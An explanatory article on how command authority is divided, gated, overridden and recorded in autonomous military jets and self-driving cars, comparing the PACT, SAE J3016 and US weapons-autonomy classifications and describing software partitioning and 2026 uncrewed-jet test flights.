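# How authority is divided, gated and certified in autonomous military aircraft and road vehicles

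## What authority means and how its levels are described

Authority in an autonomous vehicle is the permission to command one of its functions, such as steering, braking, choosing a route or releasing weapons. In an ordinary car or a crewed aeroplane, one person at the controls has nearly all of it. Once software can fly or drive, engineers, commanders and regulators must decide which person or program may command each function, when that permission passes from one to another, and what the vehicle does if this arrangement fails.

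Air forces and car makers came to this problem separately. Military aviation started with automatic systems that helped pilots, and air forces are now developing uncrewed jets to fly beside crewed fighters. The car industry started with cruise control, and companies now run taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Engineers in the two fields use many of the same words but often mean different things by them.

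Two examples show most of the difficulties. The first is an uncrewed jet that flies a few kilometres from a crewed fighter, carries missiles and searches an assigned block of airspace for hostile aircraft. The second is a car that drives itself in slow, dense motorway traffic while the person behind the wheel reads, but needs that person to take over when the traffic clears.

### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

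Everyday talk of a machine "being in control" conflates four ideas: ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability is having the skill and resources, such as time and tools, to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Authority is what a person or program is allowed to do, and designers normally grant it before the vehicle moves. Control is the loop of actually perceiving, choosing and acting to move events towards a preferred outcome. Responsibility is a duty that someone accepts beforehand and answers for afterwards.

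The motorway car shows that authority, ability, control and responsibility do not always go together. Its driving system may have the ability to drive at full motorway speed but not the authority, because the manufacturer has capped the function at traffic-jam speeds. A person who dozes off behind the wheel keeps the authority to take over, but loses the ability for some seconds and exercises no control. That person may still be responsible for missing a takeover request, the signal that a person must resume control.

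A sound design keeps three of the ideas in order, for every part of the task:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be held responsible for a function without having authority over it, or be given authority over a function without being able to perform it. Holding a person fully responsible when software does all the driving clearly violates the first of these principles.

Authority also has two layers. A program may be allowed to steer but not to change who steers. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, kept these layers apart. The driver could switch between levels of automation in either direction, while the software could normally only suggest a change. The software could start a handover to the driver when it neared its limits or detected drowsiness or distraction. It could raise the level of automation only for emergency braking or when the driver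 ignored escalating alarms. The driver could override the software even during an emergency intervention, although a person might react too slowly. The designers knew that this gave the driver authority beyond their ability, and accepted it because the law at the time required that a driver could always override.

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that whether a person should always have the last word depends on context, and examines cases in which the machine itself starts the transfer of authority. *Governance & Autonomy* (Gharib, Lollini and colleagues, 2020) describes a more graded arrangement, dividing a machine's authority over a driver into monitoring, warning and controlling. In its example, a car overtakes on a two-lane road. The assistance system has no authority when the view ahead is clear. It may monitor and warn when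 a bend or fog hides the road but roadside units can report oncoming traffic. It may brake or block the lane change if it calculates that the driver cannot complete the manoeuvre safely. The example was not tested on a road, but it shows that authority can change from moment to moment with the situation.

Flight-control engineers use "authority" in an older, narrower sense, for the share of a control surface's travel that an automatic system may command. If an elevator moves 20 degrees either way, a stability system with 10 per cent authority can move it by 2 degrees. If a fault makes the system stick at that limit, the pilot still has 18 degrees of travel to counter it. "Full-authority" digital engine controls take their name from this usage. The difference between the older sense, a physical limit, and the newer one, a permission, matters for safety because a fault can make software ignore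 a rule but cannot push an actuator beyond its stops.

### Who can hold authority

An authority holder is the person or program whose commands control a function at a given moment. A vehicle can have several holders at once, each controlling different functions. On an uncrewed jet, for example, flight software moves the control surfaces. Mission autonomy, the software that decides how the aircraft carries out its task, picks the search pattern. A ground operator can order the jet home, and the pilot of a fighter flying alongside may assign it a new area or consent to a shot. A commander with authority over all of them decides before take-off what the mission is for and which targets the jet may attack.

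Civil aviation has a similar hierarchy. US regulations define operational control of a flight as authority over starting, conducting or ending it. According to the standards body ASTM, an airline's director of operations or chief pilot approves procedures, and dispatchers and pilots apply them to individual flights.

A car has a driver, a driving system and sometimes a remote operator. The remote operator may be a remote driver, who steers and brakes from elsewhere, or a remote assistant, who gives advice or information to the driving system while it continues to drive, for example by confirming that it may pass a stationary lorry. In an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee that maintains the industry's scale of automation counted the addition of these two terms among the more important changes in that year's edition.

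The manufacturer is the least visible holder of authority. It doesn't drive the cars it has sold, but it decides where and when the driving system will engage, and it can change that decision for a whole fleet overnight with a software update. For the jet, a commander makes many of the comparable choices mission by mission.

### Gates, monitors and fallbacks

A gate is a condition that must hold before authority passes to a new holder or rises to a higher level. The motorway car's driving system engages only when the car is on a motorway, the traffic is slow and the driver is wearing a seat belt. The jet's mission autonomy gets authority to steer only after the ground operator has enabled it and the jet has entered its block of airspace. Many gates require the vehicle to be inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, airspace, weather, speeds and other conditions that engineers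 designed the function for.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the vehicle's behaviour in operation and can limit or replace another program's commands. If the jet's mission autonomy commands a turn that would carry it out of its block, the monitor substitutes a turn that stays inside. The fallback is the simpler controller or manoeuvre that takes over when the current authority holder is no longer reliable. The jet might circle and then fly home. The car hands control to the driver or, if the driver does not respond, stops in the lane.

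Developers have to persuade someone outside the project that all this works. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for the motorway car would cover slow traffic on motorways but would not show that the car is safe on country roads.

### Three scales

An authority level is one of a fixed set of ways to divide authority between people and software. British researchers drew up the PACT scale (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) for a computer assistant in a fighter cockpit. The scale has six levels, all of which can be illustrated by the task of finding a new route around a newly discovered missile site.

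| PACT level | What the computer may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing | The pilot redraws the route by hand |
| 1, at call | Advise when asked | The pilot requests a route and the computer shows one |
| 2, advisory | Advise unasked | The computer shows a new route and the pilot flies it |
| 3, in support | Act once authorised | The pilot accepts the route and the computer flies it |
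| 4, direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes | The computer announces the turn and makes it unless the pilot objects |
| 5, automatic | Act | The computer reroutes and the pilot can only interrupt |

Authority levels are set for each task rather than for the whole aircraft. A pilot could agree before take-off that the computer would release decoys at level 5, plan routes at level 3 and leave weapons at level 0. Military operators were wary of going further and letting a computer overrule them. When researchers proposed a safety net that would fly the aircraft for an incapacitated pilot until he or she recovered, operators cautiously accepted the idea but questioned its reliability, and they were hard to persuade that it needed to override the pilot's authority.

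The scale for cars is standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. It covers the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears there, but not choosing a destination.

At Level 0 the driver does the whole driving task. A car with automatic emergency braking can still be at Level 0, because the system intervenes only for a moment and takes no sustained control. Level 1 automates either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, for example, automates speed. Level 2 automates both while the driver watches the road and supervises. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) places Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Cadillac's Super Cruise at Level 2.

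From Level 3 upwards, the driving system performs the entire task while engaged. The motorway car is at Level 3, so the person may stop watching but must answer a takeover request. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. At Level 4, the system can reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, without human help, as a driverless taxi does when it develops a fault inside its permitted part of a city and parks at the roadside. Level 5 removes the limits on the operational design domain. A Level 5 car could make any trip in its region of the world that a typically skilled driver could.

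The motorway car stays at Level 3, rather than Level 4, if it can park itself only when there is an empty hard shoulder beside it. The levels also differ in how much authority the user has to end automation. Up to Level 3, the system disengages at once when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, and a designer may bar the user from taking over during a fallback to reduce the risk of a crash.

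A level in J3016 also describes a system's design rather than its performance. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International notes that observation alone cannot establish it. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

The 2021 text remains in force. Work on revising its international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, began in August 2023. In September 2026 the British standards catalogue still listed the 2021 ISO/SAE edition as current and under review.

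The third scale concerns weapons. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that the jet fires at an aircraft chosen by a human pilot is semi-autonomous, even if its seeker locks on after launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, like a loitering munition that searches an area for radars and dives on one it detects. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype of autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and stop an engagement, as a ship's crew can with a close-in gun set to fire automatically at incoming missiles. The Department applies different review rules to the categories.

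### Why the levels do not translate

PACT and J3016 both run from 0 to 5, which invites a reader to line them up. They measure different things.

| | PACT | J3016 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a level | One cockpit task | One engaged driving function | One weapon system |
| Who acts | Graded, by the consent the computer needs | Graded, by parts of the driving task | Only for engaging targets |
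| Who monitors | Not graded separately | Driver up to Level 2, system from Level 3 | Only whether operators can intervene |
| Who is the fallback | Not graded | Person up to Level 3, system from Level 4 | Not graded |
| Who selects a target | Only if targeting is the task | No such function | The main distinction |

PACT levels describe the pilot's power to consent to or revoke the computer's actions, not whether the pilot may stop watching. At PACT level 4, the computer acts unless the pilot revokes. Kim and colleagues describe new driver-assistance systems that start lane changes themselves while the driver supervises. These systems are Level 2 in J3016 and would be level 4 in PACT. If the software were changed so that each lane change needed the driver's consent, the PACT level would drop to 3, but the J3016 level would still be 2. If the driver were allowed to look away until the car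 issued a takeover request, the car would move to Level 3 in J3016, but PACT has no level to mark that difference.

The weapon categories are also independent of the other classifications. The jet could take off, search and land with no one supervising its flight, much like a Level 4 car, and still carry only semi-autonomous weapons, because a person selects every target. A fully crewed ship can carry an autonomous weapon. US military engineers also grade software by how directly it commands a hazardous function, but they use those categories for safety analysis.

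### The objection to levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. The Board's task force, made up of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many Department-funded studies of such levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". It traced most of them to popular versions of a taxonomy that the engineer Thomas Sheridan had created for NASA. Sheridan had wanted a vocabulary for how a person and a machine share work at a given moment, but others treated the levels as a series of steps for developers to work through.

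The task force argued first that no single level can describe an aircraft, because its functions change from one phase of a mission to the next, many run at once, and each can be divided differently between person and computer. In the same minute, the uncrewed jet might fly its search pattern with no one watching, share the identification of a contact with an operator, and leave the decision to shoot to the pilot flying alongside. The task force also argued that engineers who aim for a level add functions to the computer and neglect the people who work with it, so the resulting system is brittle in unexpected conditions and needs extra staff to fill the gaps.

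The task force cited surveillance drones as evidence of hidden burdens. Planners had expected 20 standing patrols, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and a single patrol could take 170 people to support. The figures show that automation does not reliably save labour. They are weaker evidence against describing autonomy in levels, since the same demand would have strained crews whatever terms the designers had used.

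Instead of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed that every design be examined from three perspectives. The first is the chain of command, from the vehicle operator through the team leader to the mission commander, because each can delegate different work to software. The second is the mission timeline. The third is a set of trade-offs, such as performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones. Designers would record who or what performs each function in each phase, and what they gave up by assigning it that way.

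The reply is that law cannot work with a continuum, because a legislator has to say which vehicles a rule covers. In type approval, where a government approves a vehicle design before sale, an official has to say yes or no to a defined thing. SAE International lists settling the scope of laws and regulations as one purpose of its J3016 levels. These levels also avoid part of the objection because they describe the function engaged at the time, so one car can be at Level 2 in the city and Level 3 in a traffic jam within the same hour.

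That reply supports categories more than a numbered scale. Kim and colleagues found that policymakers use the levels to explain automation to the public and to begin drafting, then often switch to specific functions and requirements when they write the rules. For example, UN vehicle regulations name a class of "driver control assistance systems". The finding comes from a workshop of seven European experts and some supplementary reading, which is enough to show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

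Numbering the levels also causes some confusion. SAE International calls its levels nominal, meaning they are names, not ranks, yet buyers and advertisers read Level 3 as better than Level 2, and some suppliers sell "Level 2+". In a survey cited by Kim and colleagues, 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. Specialists get terms wrong too. Kim and colleagues put "lane keeping assistance" at Level 1, using the name for a system that holds the car in the centre of its lane. SAE International uses it for a momentary correction, which it leaves off the scale.

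SAE International concedes that the system's role and the conditions in which it operates (its operational design domain) are separate matters, which the levels combine for simplicity. It asks that any accurate description give the domain as well as the level. Kim and colleagues would go further and describe what the system can do, where it can do it and what the person must do. For the public, they would use a few plainly named driving modes.

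The Defense Science Board's alternative also has a drawback, because it allows more combinations of authority levels than any approving authority can examine one by one. Ten functions with three possible levels each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. A designer who gives up levels for the whole vehicle will therefore still have to give the approving authority a short list of permitted combinations.

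## Design goals the two sectors share

Six rules recur in requirement documents for military aircraft and for cars, and they have to hold in every combination of authority a designer permits. The two sectors word them differently, and some rules are explicit in one sector but only implied in the other.

Design goals written in everyday language are hard to test. For example, "the crew can take over promptly" does not define who is in the crew or how long "promptly" is. Engineers therefore rewrite a goal as a property, a statement that is either true or false of any recorded or simulated run of the vehicle. The two expressions they need most come from temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with the order and timing of events. "Always P" means that P is true at every moment of the run. "Within t seconds, P" means that P is true at some moment between now and t seconds from now.

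Engineers usually combine the two. An example is the property "always (if the driver unfastens the seat belt, then within 2 seconds the car issues a takeover request)". A journey violates it if even one request comes three seconds after the belt is unfastened. Without the time limit, the car would only have to issue a request "eventually", and no finite recording could disprove that, because the request might have come just after the recording ended.

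In the table below, t₁ to t₄ are time limits that the designer sets for each vehicle.

| Goal in words | Checkable property |
|---|---|
| Each function has one authority holder at any moment | Always (the number of holders of each function is 1) |
| Authority rises only by permission and falls automatically | Always (if the level rises, its gate holds and an entitled person has permitted the rise); always (if the gate of the current level fails, then within t₁ the level is lower) |
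| An entitled person can override | Always (if that person gives an override command, then within t₂ that person holds the function) |
| Every loss of a required condition ends in a fallback | Always (if a required condition fails, then within t₃ a fallback holds the function) |
| Protective functions do not disturb normal operation | Always (if a protective function changes a command, a defined danger is present) |
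| The vehicle records every change of authority | Always (if a holder or level changes, then within t₄ a record exists of the time, the old and new holders and the reason) |

Lowering a program's authority and starting a fallback are separate goals, because removing permission can leave a function with nothing controlling it. If the uncrewed jet's mission autonomy loses its authority to steer when the jet leaves its block of airspace, something else must be ready to steer. The non-disturbance property is also insufficient on its own, because a collision-avoidance system that never acts would satisfy it.

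### The goals in existing requirements

NATO's *STANAG 4671*, a set of airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing uncrewed military aircraft, comes close to the goal of one holder per function. When one ground station hands an aircraft to another, every crew member must have a clear indication of which station is in control, and positive control must continue throughout the transfer. The property in the table is stricter, because these requirements do not expressly bar the other station from sending commands. They come from the first edition; the current one is NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019). The first edition does not cover weapons release or any flight in which the crew cannot predict the aircraft's actions, so it fits the jet's take-off and journey home better than its search for hostile aircraft.

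The goal applies to each function rather than to the vehicle as a whole. NATO's STANAG 4586, a separate agreement on how control stations connect to different uncrewed aircraft, defines five levels of interoperability. A station at the fourth level controls and monitors the aircraft in flight, and one at the fifth can also launch and recover it. One crew could therefore control the aircraft during its mission while another keeps authority over take-off and landing.

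For cars, the nearest statement is in a new regulation on automated driving, written by a forum that the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts. *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), from the European website Connected Automated Driving, describes the January draft. An active driving system performs all the real-time work of driving, so it alone holds authority until someone takes over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the forum's approval in June, but the regulation isn't yet binding. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless objections arrive within six months of its notice to member countries.

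The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions, but this provision does not itself forbid software to raise its own authority. NATO allows for automatic reductions in authority, since it requires a control station to tell the crew when the aircraft has switched itself to an alternate mode. The car sector has a counterpart in the HAVEit project's limits on software changing the automation level, but HAVEit was a research design with no legal force.

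The NATO requirements set clear limits on the right to override, in speeds and heights rather than seconds. During an automatic take-off, the crew must be able to stop the aircraft on the runway at any speed until stopping becomes unsafe or the nose lifts, whichever comes first. During an automatic landing, they must be able to order another circuit at any height down to the decision point, below which the aircraft might hit the ground in the attempt. The controls must allow a "rapid" reaction, but the requirements do not specify a time. SAE International's J3016 is more definite about cars up to Level 3, where the system disengages immediately on request, but it is a set of definitions and imposes no duty on manufacturers.

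Both sectors require fallbacks. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. NATO requires the flight manual to include an approved strategy for a lost link, with automatic attempts to restore the connection "in a short reasonable time", so the engineer again has to supply the number. For cars, the fallback leads to a minimal risk condition. The UN regulation's drafters use the similar term "mitigated risk condition", according to the list of amendments on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

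On the military side, it is an explicit goal that protection should not disturb normal operation. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that the requirements for Auto GCAS, a system that steers fighters away from the ground, ranked doing no harm above non-interference, and non-interference above preventing collisions. Non-interference matters in practice, the paper explains, because people switch off systems that intervene needlessly. The UN draft implies something close to this goal but doesn't state it. Its central principle is that a driving system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, which would rule out needless interventions such as braking hard on an empty road.

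### Recording who was in control

Recording is the goal that the car sector states most fully. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars like the one in the motorway example, requires them to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). In *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, Doherty (2021), co-chair of the UN working group on these recorders, said they should let investigators establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of both the driving system and the driver. The driver's status includes whether they were in a position to take over.

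UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* lists the events that need a time stamp: switching the function on or off, leaving the operational design domain, and fallback responses. A collision triggers a continuous record of the vehicle's movements and sensor information. When the working group reviewed amendments for automated lane keeping, UNECE officials discussed what to call one recorded event, the abandonment of a lane change. They also agreed that the main aim of recording was to monitor safety and identify when the driving system was in control. The data may help courts and insurers settle liability, but the officials did not design the requirements for that.

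UNECE has since moved the guidance into an annex of the new regulation. Sweden's representative asked whether officials also planned to align the storage rules in Regulation 157, so cars approved under the two regulations may temporarily keep different records. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard. The driver must be able to see activations and deactivations on the car's display, although data-protection rules may restrict access to their times.

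Military requirements are looser. Under the first edition of STANAG 4671, a ground station needs a data recorder only if the certifying authority asks for one. The recorder must store everything that crosses the command link, along with the station's status, for the last three flight hours or the aircraft's maximum flight time, whichever is shorter. The clocks of all the recorders must agree to within half a second. An investigator could work out most changes of authority from this data, but the provision does not list them as events.

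A ground recorder also cannot capture the jet's flight software taking over from its mission autonomy during a lost link, because no message about the change reaches the station. Only an onboard recorder could capture it. NATO likewise requires onboard recorders only under certain conditions, but where it does, designers must consider whether an unusual aircraft needs extra recorded data.

### A worked example

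Suppose the jet's mission autonomy has four authority levels. At Level 3 it chooses its own search pattern. At Level 2 it flies a route a person has approved, and at Level 1 it follows headings sent by the operator. At Level 0 it has no authority, and the flight software keeps the jet circling. The gate for each level is a minimum confidence in the aircraft's sensors, on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has permitted every level for this mission in advance, so only the gate can stop the autonomy from moving to a higher level.

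The simplest design uses one threshold per level: 0.80 for Level 3, 0.60 for Level 2 and 0.40 for Level 1. The table shows the level that each of three designs would set, second by second, when cloud disturbs the sensors for a few seconds. The figures are invented.

| Second | Confidence | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Separate thresholds and 3-second dwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
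| 1 | 0.79 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With one threshold per level, the jet changes level eight times in eight seconds. Each change may alter the jet's course, and the operator has no time to understand one before the next. Every change follows the rules on permission, so an engineer who checked only those rules would find no fault.

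Hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for losing and regaining a level, removes half of the changes. The jet still loses Level 3 when confidence falls below 0.80, but regains it only at 0.88. The thresholds are 0.60 and 0.68 for Level 2, and 0.40 and 0.48 for Level 1. If the true confidence is steady and each reading is off by at most 0.03 either way, the readings span no more than 0.06. This is less than the 0.08 gap between thresholds, so noise alone can cause no more than one change.

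Hysteresis does not prevent repeated level changes when confidence swings wider than the gap between the thresholds. If patches of cloud make confidence alternate between 0.90 and 0.75 every second, the jet will change level every second. A minimum dwell time limits this by requiring the jet to stay at a level for a set period before it may rise. In the table, a three-second dwell only delays the return to Level 3 from second 8 to second 10. In the alternating case, it halves the changes from 60 a minute to 30. A stricter version restarts the three-second clock whenever confidence drops below the threshold for regaining the level. The jet would then fall to Level 2 once and stay there until the cloud cleared.

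By design, neither device delays a fall in level, because a delay would leave the mission autonomy with authority after its gate had failed. An engineer can add the dwell to the list of properties as "always (if the level rises, at least 3 seconds have passed since the last change)".

### Where the goals conflict

The override property would require a jet to obey an operator's order to fly so slowly that it would stall and fall. NATO gives priority to protection in this case. Except during take-off and landing, the crew should not be able to command a speed below the minimum that the flight-control system allows, so the operator keeps authority over speed only within limits. To end a flight deliberately, the crew must take two distinct actions, which slightly delays a rightful command in order to prevent an accidental one.

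HAVEit settled the same conflict in the driver's favour, whereas J3016 lets designers build a Level 4 car that refuses a takeover during a fallback. The case for limiting an override is strongest when the person has the least time to understand the situation. If the designer limits the override, the person should bear less responsibility. The FIA, the international motoring federation, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving.

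Lowering authority quickly can also ruin a task. In the worked example, a reading only 0.01 below the threshold makes the jet abandon its search pattern at second 1, and it might lose a contact it was following. The designer could allow one bad reading before each drop in level. With separate thresholds, the jet would then keep Level 3 until second 4 and never drop below Level 2, but it would spend four of the ten seconds at a level whose gate had failed. The property would also have to be reworded as "within t₁ the gate holds again or the level is lower". The limit on t₁ depends on what the jet could do wrong in that time, since a few seconds on a poor search pattern do little harm but a missile launch is irreversible.

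A car can deal with a failure more easily than an aircraft because it can usually stop. Stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous, but the car needs no further decisions about where to go. An aircraft can stop only on the runway, where NATO requires an automatic take-off system to stop it after a serious failure at low speed. Once airborne, the aircraft needs something that can keep flying it. If its engine fails, it must remain controllable until it reaches a forced-landing area.

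The fallback property therefore guarantees less for the jet than it seems to, because "within t₃ a fallback holds the function" could be true one second after a fault, when landing is still an hour away. A car's designer can add a second limit, such as "within 60 seconds the car is stationary", but the jet's designer has to show that the fallback can cope with weather, fuel and other aircraft until the jet lands.

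The jet may also have a reason to continue after a fault, because turning for home could endanger the pilot of a crewed fighter it is protecting. NATO allows for such cases through "special military modes", in which an aircraft may operate below the standard's normal level of safety. When these modes are inactive, they must not reduce the safety of the rest of the system. National authorities must restrict how the aircraft operates to compensate for the reduced safety or, where they cannot, record the lower level of safety in its type certificate and formally accept the risk. A passenger's wish to arrive on time would not justify a similar exception for a car.

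## Keeping certified control software apart from mission and driving software

A fallback must keep working when the system it backs up fails. If the uncrewed jet's mission autonomy and flight software ran as one program, a mistake in the search logic could corrupt the data used to keep the wings level, leaving nothing to fly the jet home. Engineers therefore separate the two with a partition, a boundary enforced by hardware and the operating system that lets one program affect another only through a short list of permitted messages.

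A partition also reduces the amount of software that needs the most demanding approval. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that this matters for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, because the usual checks don't work on them. Under DO-178C, the main standard for civil aviation software, developers must show that code meets its requirements and give confidence that it does nothing else. They test each requirement, then look for code that no test has exercised, but nothing in a learned component's source code can be traced to a requirement. Cofer proposes surrounding the component with software that stops any surprising behaviour from affecting safety.

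### How a partition works

Suppose the mission autonomy needs the jet to turn onto a heading of 240 degrees. It has no means of moving the control surfaces. It can only send the flight software a message, using a fixed vocabulary of headings, heights, speeds and routes, with a time stamp and a serial number. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The flight software first checks that the message comes from the current authority holder, has arrived undamaged and is less than 200 milliseconds old. It then rejects values that make no sense, such as a heading of 400 degrees, and compares the request with the jet's limits and its assigned airspace. If the request passes, the flight software works out how to move the control surfaces, and it limits the steepness of the turn regardless of the request. It then reports whether it accepted, changed or refused the request, so that the mission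 autonomy can plan again.

Programs can also disturb each other through the resources they share:

| Resource | Possible interference | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | The mission program gets stuck in a loop and uses all the computing time | A separate computer, or fixed time slots on a shared one |
| Memory | The mission program overwrites the flight software's data | Hardware that blocks writing outside a program's own area |
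| Power | A short circuit in the mission computer drains the supply | Separate supplies, each with its own circuit breaker |
| Data network | The mission program floods the network with messages | A limit on how many messages it can send per second |

Running both programs on one computer in separate time slots saves weight, but both then depend on the same power supply and chip. On a multicore chip, a busy program can also slow the other by competing for memory access, even if neither can alter the other's data.

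The flight software also needs a rule for when messages from the mission autonomy stop arriving. If messages are due ten times a second and three in a row are missing, the flight software stops following the last command and levels the wings. Otherwise a jet that was turning when the mission autonomy crashed would keep turning. The jet starts to circle after two seconds and flies home if the mission autonomy hasn't recovered within a minute. A program that restarts must pass its gate again before it regains authority, because the fault that stopped it may still be there.

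### A standard boundary for US military aircraft

The US Air Force maintains this boundary in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, by buying their mission autonomy separately from the airframes. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, connects the two. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft maker supplies the "flight autonomy" that performs basic flight functions and integrates the mission autonomy, which another company can supply. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* adds that a consortium including the Air Force developed the standard and a kit for writing compatible software.

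*Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) describes A-GRA as a "platform agnostic messaging standard". A messaging standard can define what may cross the boundary between certified control software and mission software, but the aircraft still needs its processors, memory and power arranged so that nothing else crosses.

Official claims about how new software affects airworthiness have varied in strength. In its 2025 slides, the U.S. Air Force says that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect, and Liu and Noble write of "reduced" effects. The Air Force went further when it announced the standard's public release in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, promising rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a new mission program can combine permitted commands in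 ways that nobody has tested on that aircraft. Whether such a change needs new approval is a separate question.

### What the 2026 flights showed

In February 2026, General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A with Sidekick, mission autonomy software from Collins Aerospace. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), the ground station acted as a simple gate because it had to activate the autonomy mode first. An operator then sent commands to the jet, which carried them out for more than four hours.

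Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported that Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with two mission programs on 24 February. The jet took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril then switched to its own program, Lattice, which flew the same test points before the jet landed, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026). General Atomics had made a similar switch in 2025, between Hivemind and its own TacACE software, during a flight of an older jet, the MQ-20 Avenger.

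The YFQ-44A flight is good evidence that one aircraft can accept mission software from different companies. Portability also requires one program to work on different aircraft, and the evidence for that is more mixed. Hivemind has flown several types of aircraft, including two BQM-177A target drones in a US Navy demonstration that Southern Maryland News Net credits with major progress on the Navy's A-GRA interfaces. But Shield AI's Ben Bradley told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, that the Air Force had paired Hivemind with Anduril's jet for flight tests. Hivemind had run on the General Atomics jet only in simulation.

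Estimates of the work involved also differ. Bradley said fitting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes weeks. The government's page for the standard, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, says companies can move software between platforms "in hours rather than months". Both could be right if the first installation takes weeks and later swaps take hours, but the February flights did not measure either.

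The flights provide much less evidence about safety, because they were planned tests and the Air Force was still checking basic skills. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit developing tactics for the jets, said the software, like a student pilot, must first show that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft. To test the partition itself, engineers would deliberately crash the mission program halfway through a hard turn, flood the network, send damaged messages and switch programs at the worst moment, then check that the flight software kept control each time.

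A crash six weeks later showed that the protected flight software can also fail. On 6 April a YFQ-42A was destroyed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says a review traced the accident to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot is part of the flight software, so separating it from the mission autonomy would not have prevented the crash.

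*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports the president's statement that the aircraft's new autopilot had made only about 43 flights. The company's standard autopilot had made close to 700,000, on aircraft that manoeuvre far less. The Air Force's argument for frequent mission updates assumes that the underlying flight software is already settled, but the YFQ-42's was still new.

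### Centaur on the Gripen E

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a crewed Gripen E fighter. Centaur made three flights over the Baltic Sea from 28 May to 3 June. Airframer reports that Centaur took full control of the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire, while a safety pilot stood by.

Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* attributes the quick installation of Centaur to the Gripen's avionics, which separate safety-critical flight software from mission applications. According to European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025), Saab put Centaur in the core avionics of a standard aircraft, where it communicated with the flight-control system. Saab stressed that Centaur did not run on a stand-alone computer added for the trial. The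 safety of this arrangement therefore depends on the avionics keeping programs apart internally.

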